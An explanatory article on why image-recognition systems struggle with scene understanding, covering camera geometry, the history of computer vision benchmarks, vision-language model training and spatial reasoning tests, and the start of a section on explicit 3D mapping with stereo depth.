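# Visual scene understanding: why machines that recognise images struggle to understand environments

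## Recognising an image and understanding a scene

Computer vision is the branch of computer science concerned with getting information about the world from images. One part of the field is recognition, in which a program names an image or its parts. Scene understanding is the broader task of working out from images what is in a place, how it is laid out, what is happening, what may happen next and what someone could do there. Programs that recognise things well have existed for more than a decade, but scene understanding has been much harder to achieve, partly because images leave out information about a scene and partly because of how researchers have trained and tested their programs.

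Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used a photograph of Barack Obama to show how wide the gap is between recognising an image and understanding a scene. According to Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, Pete Souza took the picture on 9 August 2010 in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas in Austin. Marvin Nicholson, Obama's trip director, is weighing himself. Behind him, Obama has put a toe on the scale, and people in the background are laughing.

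In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) listed what a viewer has to work out before the picture is funny, including some facts about space. The room has three mirrors, so several of the people in the picture are reflections, not additional people. The scale covers only a few white pixels that blend into the background, and viewers find it mainly from Nicholson's posture because they know how people stand when they weigh themselves. They also have to work out that Obama's foot is on top of the scale, which is a fact about the three-dimensional room rather than the shoe's position in the image.

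The rest has little to do with shapes. A scale measures force, so the push from the foot will make the reading too high. Nicholson cannot see the foot and probably cannot feel such a slight push. People tend to be sensitive about their weight, so the reading will puzzle him in a second or two. The onlookers are laughing because they expect his confusion, and it is a little funnier because the president is the one pressing on the scale.

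Karpathy also mistook the locker room for a hallway, but he still understood nearly everything going on in it. Tests at the time rewarded systems for naming a scene correctly even if they understood nothing about it. This is partly why he judged computer vision and AI to be "really, really far away" in his post.

### The standard tasks

In classification, the simplest form of recognition, a program receives a whole image and names the categories present in it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known version, which comes from the ImageNet competition. Each photograph had one correct label out of 1,000, and a program scored if that label was among its five guesses.

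In detection, the program must also draw a rectangular box around every object in the target categories. The organisers scored this on recall (the share of real objects the program found) and precision (the share of its boxes that were correct). Semantic segmentation assigns a category to each pixel, so a crowd becomes one region marked "person". Instance segmentation also identifies which pixels belong to each person.

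Depth estimation calculates the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows, without naming it. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey of methods that work from one picture, distinguishes metric depth from relative depth. Metric depth is in real units such as metres. Relative depth is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift, so if D is a valid answer, αD + β is equally valid. If only the scale is unknown, depths of 2, 3 and 5 for three objects are equivalent to depths of 4, 6 and 10.

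A program that did all of this perfectly on Souza's photograph would return a few category names, a box round each person (and very likely round each reflection), exact outlines of the shoe and the scale, and the distance to every visible surface. That output would not explain why the photograph is funny.

Scene understanding adds the layout of the whole place, including the far side of the bench and the floor behind the people, whereas a depth map covers only surfaces that face the camera. It also adds relations such as "on", "behind" and "inside". These are hard to infer from overlap in the image, because a shoe resting on the scale and a shoe held just above it overlap the scale in almost the same way. Physical state is even harder to detect, since a foot that merely touches the scale and a foot that leans on it may produce practically the same pixels, although only the leaning foot changes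 the reading. Scene understanding also includes events, which have causes and consequences outside the instant of the photograph, and possible actions, often called affordances. For example, a person can step on the scale, and Nicholson could turn round and catch the culprit.

The boundary is blurred. Good outlines and depths help in working out relations, and some researchers would already count metric depth as part of scene understanding. But a system could be perfectly accurate on the standard tasks and still be unable to predict that Nicholson is about to misread his weight.

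### Why an image does not fix a scene

Some of the difficulty is there before anyone writes a program, because a camera discards information. The simplest model of a camera is a box with a pinhole in one side. Light from a point in the scene travels in a straight line through the hole and lands on the image plane. Let X be the point's sideways distance from the camera's axis, Z its distance in front of the camera, and f the focal length, which is the distance from the pinhole to the image plane. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, derives the point's horizontal position u in the image from similar triangles:

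u = fX/Z

The same rule gives the vertical position, with height in place of X. If f is in pixels, u is too. For a flat object facing the camera, the formula also converts the object's real width into its width in the image.

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 2 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres spans 700 × 2/10 = 140 pixels. An object 1 metre wide at 5 metres also spans 700 × 1/5 = 140 pixels, so measuring their widths in pixels cannot distinguish the two.

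This ambiguity applies to any scene, because if every length is multiplied by the same factor k, k cancels: f(kX)/(kZ) = fX/Z. A kitchen gives the same pinhole image as a perfect one-tenth model of it photographed from one-tenth of the distance. A real lens blurs whatever lies away from its focal distance, which may reveal the model. An unknown lens adds to the ambiguity. At f = 1,400 pixels, a 2-metre object 20 metres away also spans 140 pixels, and *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* identifies variation between cameras as a particular obstacle to metric depth.

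A pixel fixes only the direction of a point in the scene, which lies somewhere along a ray from the camera through that pixel. A second photograph from another position supplies a second ray, and the place where the rays cross gives the point's position relative to the two cameras. The absolute size is still unknown because, as Birchfield points out, a scene twice as large, photographed by cameras twice as far apart, produces the same pair of images. When he reconstructed a bronze sculpture from two views, he had to supply the true distance between the cameras to get its size right. A robot also needs one known length, such as the spacing of its two cameras or the distance its wheels have rolled.

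Like size, shape is ambiguous. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that any flat line drawing is consistent with infinitely many three-dimensional structures. Yet people can usually reconstruct a single solid object from one.

Viewers can judge distance from a picture by using what they know about the objects in it. The projection formula can be rearranged as Z = fX/u, so a viewer who recognises the 140-pixel object as a door, and knows that this sort of door is 2 metres wide, can calculate that it is 10 metres away. *Size-to-depth* (2018) proposes a depth method based on the same relationship: for a fixed focal length and a fixed size in the image, an object's distance is proportional to its real size. Recognition helps with geometry here, which is one reason to be wary of treating them as competing approaches. Texture and overlap also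 provide cues to depth, because the pattern on a tiled floor gets finer with distance and a nearer object hides part of a farther one.

Current depth programs learn such cues statistically from very large collections of images. The cues usually hold in ordinary scenes but fail with a dolls' house. *Any to Full* (2026), a paper on completing partial depth measurements, reviews recent methods that estimate depth in metres by building in assumptions about cameras or objects. It still describes the ambiguity of scale as "fundamentally unsolved" wherever reliable metric measurements are lacking.

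Occlusion removes information more completely, because the pixels contain no trace of the hidden thing. Each pixel records only the nearest opaque surface along its ray, so a table hides the legs of the chair behind it, and a cupboard door hides whatever is in the cupboard. A person who assumes that the chair has four legs is relying on experience of other chairs.

Light causes a third kind of confusion. The brightness a camera records is roughly the amount of light falling on a surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. A white wall that reflects 80% of the light, standing in shade at a quarter of full strength, sends back 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same amount as a dark wall that reflects 20% in full light (0.2 × 1 = 0.2). Recorded colour also depends on both the light and the surface, so white paper comes out orange under a tungsten bulb and bluish under an overcast sky.

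Birchfield works through one classic remedy, the "grey-world" method, which assumes that the colours in a scene average out to neutral grey. If a photograph averages out to orange, the method treats the cast as an effect of the lighting and rescales the colours. On a small test scene with a warm cast, this cut the mean error per pixel from 18.98 to 7.43 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some error remained because a coloured circle dominated the scene, so the scene's colours did not average to grey.

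Any method that infers a scene from one image, however sophisticated, has more unknowns than measurements. Each pixel provides three measurements, the red, green and blue values. The unknowns include the surface's distance, its tilt, its reflectance in each colour, the light falling on it and whatever is behind it. More viewpoints can help with some of these, but the method has to infer the rest from prior knowledge of what the world is usually like.

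For Souza's photograph, that knowledge includes the usual height of a man, how a scale works and people's vanity about their weight. Karpathy called the pixel values "just a tip of a huge iceberg". Nobody in 2012 had a dataset about how scales work, for example, and he worried as much about where such data would come from as about the program that would use it.

### From the summer of 1966 to ImageNet

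Early researchers did not expect this to be so hard. In July 1966 Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a plan for the group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". The program would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones. The scenes were to contain balls, bricks and cylinders in July, cigarette packs and batteries in August, and tools and cups after that.

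For July, the plan specified objects that did not overlap, faces with a uniform colour or texture, and a homogeneous background. These conditions removed occlusion and most of the difficulty with surfaces. The plan was still sensible in some ways. Papert chose vision partly because people could work on its sub-problems separately, and he recognised that separating objects from background required considerable analysis of shape and surface. But the project did not deliver the system he had described, and work in the following years stayed close to toy blocks. By the mid-1970s researchers could interpret line drawings of plain blocks very well, using a catalogue of the ways edges can meet at a corner, but these methods did not carry over to richer scenes.

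David Marr, a neuroscientist who joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1973, thought that researchers in the field had been writing programs without first stating what the programs were supposed to compute. In a book published in 1982, after his death, he argued that vision turns images into a description of shapes and their positions in stages. The visual system first computes a "primal sketch" from an array of brightness values. This sketch records edges, blobs, line endings and how they group together. The system then computes a "2½-D sketch", which gives the orientation and rough distance of each visible surface relative to the viewer. Finally, it builds a 3-D model, which describes an object as volumes arranged around the object's own axes. The 3-D model of a chair therefore stays the same as the viewer walks round it, although the 2½-D sketch changes at every step.

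Marr drew part of his inspiration from patients with brain damage, whom the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described in a 1973 lecture. Patients with damage to the right parietal lobe could name a water pail and explain its use when they saw it from the side, but when shown the same pail from above, they denied that it could be a pail. Many patients with damage on the left had lost their language and could not name anything, yet they could convey that they had grasped an object's shape, even from odd angles. These cases persuaded Marr that the main purpose of vision was to recover shape and that a system could do this without knowing what the object was, though they did not show how to build such a system.

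Later recognition programs learned the many ways an object could appear in a picture, rather than recovering its solid form, and they needed a large number of pictures to do so. ImageNet supplied them. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories, and its yearly competition used part of this collection. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the first competition, in 2010, had 1,000 categories and about 1.46 million images, while PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before it, had 20 categories and 19,737 images.

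In 2010, the best entry's five guesses did not include the correct label for 28.2% of the test images. The best entry in 2011 had an error of 25.8%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that reduced the error to 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next team. Almost everyone switched to such networks within a year. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, and Birchfield gives 2.25% for 2017.

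### Learning a label without learning a layout

A deep network of this kind is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. The early layers respond to edges between light and dark, later layers respond to combinations of those edges, and the last layer produces a score for each category, as *Helping robots see the big picture* explains with the example of a dog. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and the 2012 network had about 60 million of them. Training begins with random weights. The network turns its scores for a photograph into probabilities, and the training program compares these with the label that a person gave. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. For a photograph of a dog, the penalty is about 4.6 if the network gave "dog" a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if it gave 90%. A procedure called backpropagation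 works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. After many passes through about a million photographs, the network labels new ones correctly too. But the penalty depends only on the probability given to the correct label. A dog on the sofa, a dog behind the sofa and a dog in a mirror all have the same label, so training gives the network no reason to distinguish them and some reason to ignore the difference. Engineers even flip training photographs left to right to get more examples, which swaps the two sides of the room but leaves the label unchanged.

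The competition's own results show a sign of this. Russakovsky and colleagues grouped the categories by the real size of the object and took the best performance from the submitted entries. For the largest objects, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, the programs named the category correctly 96.4% of the time, but they both named it and placed the box correctly only 73.4% of the time, the worst result for any size. The organisers attribute this to the distinctive backgrounds such objects tend to have, which are enough to identify the object but do not help locate it. Such a cue is called a shortcut, because it lets a program answer a test correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Later experiments have found many more shortcuts.

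"Human level" here rests mostly on one person choosing from a list of 1,000 categories. This annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images, had an error of 12.0% on 258. By 2017, the best networks had an error below the better annotator's 5.1%.

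The network and the annotators made different kinds of errors, which matters more than the totals. Most of the better annotator's mistakes came from not knowing the categories well enough, with 37% due to fine distinctions such as breeds of dog and another 24% to not realising that the right category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved objects that were small or thin in the picture, and none of the annotator's did. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute this difference to context. A few feathers near someone's hand, for example, are probably a quill, because people hold quills. Viewers find the scale under Nicholson's feet in the same way. A little scene understanding would have helped the network with small and thin objects. The organisers left open how computers and people would compare on more complex image understanding.

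### Four views of what is missing

Researchers disagree about what a system that labels images well still lacks. Some think it lacks nothing special, and that general vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, will learn to understand scenes with more and better training. Others think a machine needs an explicit three-dimensional map, in which it can look up where things are instead of guessing again from each picture. A third group emphasises prediction and builds world models, which learn how a scene will look or change, often given an action. A fourth thinks understanding comes from acting, so a machine must learn it by moving around and handling things. Karpathy suspected in 2012 that something like this might be unavoidable.

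## First view: general vision-language models will learn to understand scenes

People who hold the first view expect a large enough model to learn scene understanding from images, video, text and practice at reasoning, as earlier models learned translation, without any components built specially for space. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), from Google DeepMind's robotics team, presents a version of this view and proposes building robots on the abilities of a general vision-language model. The model would first need "embodied reasoning", the paper's term for the knowledge a machine needs to act in the physical world, such as the 3D structure of a room, the relations between objects and intuitive physics. The follow-up, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), reports that this ability improves when the model does more computation before it answers.

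A model called CLIP is a precedent for such hopes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it to match photographs from the internet with their captions, and it also learned to read text in images, recognise actions and work out where a photograph was taken. It equalled a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that network had trained on. Its performance rose smoothly with the amount of computation used in training.

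Vision-language models have been slower to learn spatial skills, and people who hold this view mostly blame the data. A caption might mention a cup and a plate, but it would rarely mention that they are 40 centimetres apart. SpatialVLM, a 2024 paper, hypothesised that these models were poor at spatial questions because their training data contained little spatial information, not because of their architecture.

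### From pixels to an answer

Suppose someone gives a VLM a photograph of a table and asks, "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" The software first resizes the image and cuts it into square patches. One common encoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned layer turns these values into a vector (a list of numbers), and the encoder adds a code for the patch's position.

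Smaller patches preserve finer detail but require more computation. Patches 8 pixels wide would give 784 vectors and 16 times as many comparisons, because the encoder compares every patch with every other. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, likens large patches to "visual words".

The visual encoder then passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of information from the others. A vector that at first represented only a few brown pixels may end up representing part of a cup's handle, with some information about the plate beside it.

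Next, a small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives them together with the question, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It adds one token to the answer and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Lin, Huang and Han (2026), in *Beyond Single Expert*, write the whole process as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

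P(Y | V, X) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | g(F), X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

V is the image or video, X is the question and Y is the answer, whose tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on. F is the set of vectors from the encoder, and g is the projector. ∏ means the probabilities of successive tokens are multiplied together. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and then gives the end-of-answer token a probability of 0.98, the complete answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88.

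The formula has no explicit coordinates, objects or rooms. If the model represents the layout of the table at all, it does so in its vectors. Supporters of the first view see this as an advantage because the same parts can handle any question about any image.

### Learning from captions

Many visual encoders learn from a contrastive objective, which trains them to match images with the right captions. Radford and colleagues first trained their model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler version that ignored word order learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times as efficiently, and replacing prediction with matching made it another four times as efficient.

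The training program takes a batch of N images with their N captions. An image encoder turns image i into a vector xᵢ, a text encoder turns caption i into a vector yᵢ, and both vectors are scaled to length 1. The similarity of an image and a caption is the dot product xᵢ·yⱼ, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the penalty as:

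L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( e^(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + ln( e^(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption i. The number t, which the model also learns, controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

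Here is a batch of two, with t = 10:

| Similarity | "a dog on a sofa" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of the bus | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For the photograph of the dog, the correct caption gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. The correct caption for the photograph of the bus also gets 0.88. When captions are matched to photographs instead, the correct photograph gets 0.95 for the dog caption and 0.73 for the bus caption. The four penalties are 0.13, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.31, and L is their average, about 0.15. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the matching pairs and lower the others.

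The model can do well on this batch just by telling a dog from a bus. If the batch also has the caption "a dog under a sofa", with a similarity of 0.29 to the dog photograph, the probability of the correct caption falls to 0.49 and the penalty for that photograph rises from 0.13 to 0.71. To reduce that penalty, the encoders have to represent the difference between "on" and "under". Captions this similar probably seldom appear in the same batch of web data, so the objective mostly rewards encoders for recognising what is in the picture.

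Scale helps with this to some extent. CLIP trained on 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768, so each batch had over a billion mismatched pairings. But Zhai and colleagues found that the benefit of larger batches levels off at about that size. Their method, SigLIP, scores each pairing separately. The probability of a match is 1/(1 + e^−(t x·y + b)), where b is another learned number. Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10, so a pair with a similarity of 0.3 begins at about 0.1%, which is suitably low because nearly all the pairings are wrong. SigLIP is more efficient to run across many chips and works better with small batches, but it still rewards the model only for matching whole captions with whole images.

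### Newer ways to train the visual part

Recent models depart from this recipe. SigLIP 2 adds captioning and the prediction of hidden parts of the image, according to *OpenVision 3* (2026). *VIVAS* (2026) describes a VLM that must predict pieces of the image as well as words. Its total penalty is the text penalty plus half the image penalty, which encourages the model to represent details that no caption mentions.

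*LeVLJEPA* (2026) drops the mismatched pairs and instead trains the model to predict an image's representation from its text and vice versa. The paper argues that VLMs now use the vectors of all the patches, whereas contrastive training mainly shapes a single summary vector for the image. When used as the visual part of a VLM, the new encoder beat the others in the comparison on three visual question-answering tests.

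The most radical change is to remove the encoder and feed the patches almost directly to the language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this approach from Fuyu in 2023 through later models such as EVE and NEO. The approach is a good test of the first view. If a pretrained encoder supplies something that a general network cannot learn, models without one should perform worse at any size.

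Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched models of 11 sizes with and without a visual encoder. At the largest scale, the models without one needed about 1.6 times as much computation to do equally well on data that combined images and text. The gap shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues beyond the measured range, the researchers predict that the gap will close at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what they estimate went into training Kimi K2.5, a large recent model. By the same extrapolation, it would close much later for captioning, reading text and understanding screens, which depend more on perception than science questions do.

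These experiments also show that a VLM learns to see indirectly. The training penalty applied only to words, so the image vectors improved only when the model used them to predict text. At first the vectors were uninformative and received little attention. Later, in the 8-billion-parameter models, the share of attention on the image in one middle layer jumped from 22% to 65%, and the penalty dropped sharply.

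Models without a visual encoder learn the layout of images only after a lot of training. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares models with and without an encoder on ordinary images and on shuffled ones, which no longer have a usable layout. On shuffled images, the two did about equally well for five of six types of image, so the encoder's advantage came from capturing layout. On images of text, after 40 billion tokens of training, the model with an encoder had 0.70 nats (about one bit) of layout information and the model without one had 0.06. Models without encoders do learn layout at the scale companies train them, which supports the first view, but reading digits in the right order on a page is much easier than working out the layout of a kitchen.

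### Generating spatial questions

If the problem is a lack of spatial data, an obvious solution is to generate it. SpatialVLM began this line of work. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues (2026), describes its pipeline. Existing programs outlined the objects in ordinary internet photographs and estimated the distance to each one in metres. The pipeline then placed the objects in 3D, calculated relations between them, and inserted the results into templates such as "How far is [A] from [B]?" It produced about 2 billion examples of 38 types of question.

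The calculation is the pinhole formula rearranged as X = uZ/f. Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels, and a cup and a plate are both 2 metres away, one 70 pixels left of the image's centre and the other 70 pixels right. Each is 20 centimetres from the camera's axis, so they are 40 centimetres apart. If the depth program overestimates both distances by a quarter, the pipeline records 50 centimetres, and the VLM learns from the wrong figure.

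Later projects reduced such errors by using 3D scans of real rooms. SPAR-7M has 7 million questions of 33 types, mostly about indoor scans, and SenseNova-SI combines 4 million existing examples with 4.5 million new ones. Many of the new examples cover skills that earlier collections neglected, such as imagining a scene from another viewpoint. In both SpatialVLM and the projects based on scans, the trained model can work without the geometric data used to create its training examples. SpatialVLM, for example, takes only a photograph and a question.

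Supplying geometric data can also help, but only if the model has been trained to use it. The survey reports that models trained with depth images scored over 99% on a depth test, compared with 84–90% for models given ordinary images. GPT-4o had no such training, and its accuracy on objects' positions fell from 70.6% to 61.8% when it was given depth images.

It is less clear how general the resulting skills are. In one project, training on a single type of spatial task helped little with unrelated tasks and sometimes made the model worse at them, although training on the whole dataset improved scores on every outside test. Some models also lost a little general ability. The model trained on SPAR-7M fell from 2,323 to 2,163 on a general test of VLMs, but a matched control model scored 2,186, so the spatial data probably caused only a small part of the fall. Only 10 of the 28 works in the survey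 relied mainly on test questions from outside their own data pipeline. The results of the other 18 may partly reflect how well a model has learned patterns in the way a program generated the questions.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning needs less data. The model attempts a question, often several times, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to good answers. Spatial questions suit this method because a scan or simulator can supply the correct answer, and nobody has to write out the reasoning.

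A checker can also give partial credit for measurements. Several projects test their models with mean relative accuracy, which applies ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. If the true distance is 2 metres and the model answers 2.24 metres, the error is 12% and the relative accuracy is 88%. The answer passes eight of the ten thresholds and scores 0.8. Other projects count any answer within 25% as correct, so the same answer would score 1. This is one reason to be careful when comparing results across papers.

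SpatialThinker, one of the systems in the survey, learned from only about 7,000 questions. It was rewarded for correct answers and for identifying the right objects and relations along the way. Across 14 tasks, it did better than models trained in the ordinary way on examples or with simpler reinforcement learning. SpaceR went further by having its model mark objects on a grid map of the scene and rewarding it for putting them in the right places.

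Such results suggest that the general model already has some of the ability and that training mainly teaches the model to use it. However, the ViGoRL project found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model produced reasoning less tied to the image than when the model had first been trained on good examples.

### Letting the model work on the image

A model can also use tools to examine an image while it reasons. The simplest is cropping. Suppose a photograph is 2,240 pixels wide and contains a pressure gauge 160 pixels wide. Reducing the photograph to a width of 224 pixels shrinks the gauge to 16 pixels, the width of a single patch. If the model instead crops a 224-pixel square around the gauge from the original, the gauge covers about 10 × 10 patches, and the needle may become readable. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) uses gauge reading as an example of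 embodied reasoning.

Drawing on an image and measuring it can help a model with geometry. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows how Google's Gemini 4 Argon uses a robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. Software draws a grid of 2-centimetre squares over the picture from the arm's camera and labels it with positions on the table. Argon can also write code that calls a function to convert a point in the image into a position in the room. It looks at a new picture after each movement and tries again if a grasp fails.

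A single pixel determines only a ray, so the function also needs the height of the surface. In one of Rao's examples, the surface is 1.5 centimetres above the table, and the function returns the point where the ray reaches that height. Argon decides what to measure and why, but the function calculates the position from the camera's calibration and ordinary geometry. People who favour explicit maps could fairly say that this is a small part of what they have been asking for.

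Models now routinely use tools for visual tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), they can run code and view parts of images to complete 200 tasks based on files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57% on the harder grading criteria, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54%. The tasks also require research and writing, so the remaining 43% cannot all be attributed to errors in vision.

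### The evidence from ERQA

The best single piece of evidence for the first view is the rise in scores on Embodied Reasoning Question Answering (ERQA), a test that the Gemini Robotics team released in March 2025. Its 400 multiple-choice questions, which the team labelled by hand, cover spatial relations, the paths of moving objects, the state of objects, which action to take and whether a task is on course. In 28% of the questions, the model has to combine information from more than one image, for example by finding the same object in two of them.

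| Model | Date | ERQA | ERQA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35.5% | |
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 47.0% | |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | February 2025 | 48.3% | |
| GPT-5 | Late 2025 | 59.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 87% | |

Asking the early models to reason step by step helped all of them and raised Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental to 54.8%. Rao reports that Argon reached its 87% by "pure reasoning", which presumably means without image tools. With 400 questions, the sampling error on that score is less than 2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the 21-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro. Argon is a general model and was given no map or separate geometry module.

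The late-2025 scores come from a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which criticised ERQA and built a harder test, *ERQA+*. No ERQA question has more than four options and many have only two, so guessing works fairly well. Many of the images come from older public datasets that models may have seen in training. The new test has 800 questions about recent video from robots and people at work, and many require the model to sort, match or count. The group removed questions that a language model could answer without the image.

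Gemini 3 Pro lost about 9 points on the new test and GPT-5 lost about 14. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the group also removed questions that weaker models found easy. The scores on individual skills are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% at matching places across views but only 38% at ordering objects by distance, which depends on 3D layout. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year older than Argon, so these results do not show what Argon would get wrong.

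*ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026), a separate test from ERQA, gives some support to the general approach. Yang and Fernando wrote its 1,766 new questions with the help of AI, most of them about images from the original ERQA. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, scored 81.9%, and RoboBrain2.5-8B, a specialised model of the same size, scored 80.8%. The specialised model did better on the order of events and on planning paths, but the test seems to have included only about 15 questions on each.

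Smaller models can still benefit from specialised vision. Lin and colleagues added information from five visual models, including models of geometry, depth and motion, to a general VLM. Their system scored 63.8% on VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, compared with 57.2% for the best earlier system with added spatial information. No single source of information was best for every task. These results count against the strictest form of the first view, although its supporters can reply that a larger model might learn the same things from more data.

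### Answering questions and keeping track of a place

The main objection is that a model can answer questions about images without being able to keep track of a real place. In ERQA, a person has already chosen the images, written a question that can be answered from them, and listed the options. Someone tidying a kitchen has to decide where to look, remember that the cup is in the cupboard after closing the door, and notice that somebody else has moved the plate. A model could do well on the test and still start again with each picture, representing the same kitchen slightly differently every time. VLMs have also failed on images that people find very simple, so it is risky to infer broad ability from a high score.

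Google's researchers accept part of this. *Gemini Robotics* notes that a machine in the physical world must go beyond passive understanding and learn to act. Hansen and Xu (2026) wrote in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that for robots in everyday environments "accurate spatial reasoning is not enough", because they also have to keep up with events. Their model, which watches continuous video, identified the moment when something important happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. But it correctly judged which fifth of a task a robot had reached only 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 20%. The model seems to be worse at following the state of an activity than at spotting an event.

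People who hold the first view reply that a general model can learn to handle video, memory and action too, and that progress already extends beyond single images. On Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, Gemini 4 Carbon equals the human score for drawing floor plans from photographs. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts general language models first and second in its ranking of systems that control robots.

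They can also point out that a general model can build a representation of a place when it needs one. In another of Rao's demonstrations, Argon had to make a four-legged robot step on the pedal of a rubbish bin and drop cans inside. It first built a simulated copy of the bin, with moving parts, and practised on that before trying the real one. This answers the criticism that such models can only react to pictures. But Argon did use an explicit 3D model of the scene for this task, so the disagreement is partly about whether engineers should build in such a model or let the general model create one when needed.

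## Second view: a machine needs an explicit three-dimensional map

Researchers who hold the second view think a robot should maintain a 3D model of its surroundings all the time, not just when a general model determines that one is worth building. The robot has to locate objects in metres, retain those locations when its camera turns away, and correct them when new images conflict with them.

Andrew Davison, a robot vision researcher at Imperial College London, calls this ability "Spatial AI". *FutureMapping* (Davison, 2018) gives the example of a household robot that cleans and tidies a set of rooms. The robot has to notice when furniture has moved, and to recognise and handle objects. Davison proposes that a device needs a general and lasting representation of the scene if it works for a long time, does many tasks (including some its designers did not foresee) and communicates with people.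 This representation should be "close to metric 3D geometry, at least locally". Requiring accuracy only "locally" makes this easier to achieve, because a robot may need to know to the centimetre how far a mug is from the edge of the counter, but can be wrong by half a metre about where the far end of the building is.

Luca Carlone's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adds names and relations to the geometry. Hughes, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Foundations of Spatial Perception for Robotics*, point out that a robot can obey "go to position [X, Y, Z]" with geometry alone. To fetch the cup of tea someone left on the dining room table, it also needs concepts such as "cup", "table", "room" and "on", tied to the same coordinates. They also want the map to grow only with the size of the environment, not with the time the robot spends there.

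### Depth from two cameras

A map in metres needs measured distances, and two cameras side by side can supply them. Suppose both face the same way and the right camera is a distance B, called the baseline, to the right of the left one. A point at depth Z, a distance X to the right of the left camera's axis, appears in the left image at u_L = fX/Z, by the pinhole formula. The point is only X − B from the right camera's axis, so it appears in the right image at u_R = f(X − B)/Z. Subtracting one from the other removes X:

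d = u_L − u_R = fB/Z, so Z = fB/d

The shift d is called the disparity. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 metres, fB is 84, so a disparity of 10 pixels means the point is 8.4 metres away. If the program is wrong by one pixel and measures 9, it calculates 9.3 metres. At a disparity of 40 pixels the point is 2.1 metres away, and the same error changes the result by only about 5 centimetres. The error per pixel is roughly Z²/(fB), so a point four times as far away has an error sixteen times as large. This is why a small robot with two cameras can measure the distance to a nearby table more accurately than the distance to the end of a corridor.

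The formula also works only if the program has matched the right pair of pixels. The program can mismatch them on a plain white wall, where the pixels look much alike, or in a window, where the two cameras may capture different reflections.

### Building a map while moving

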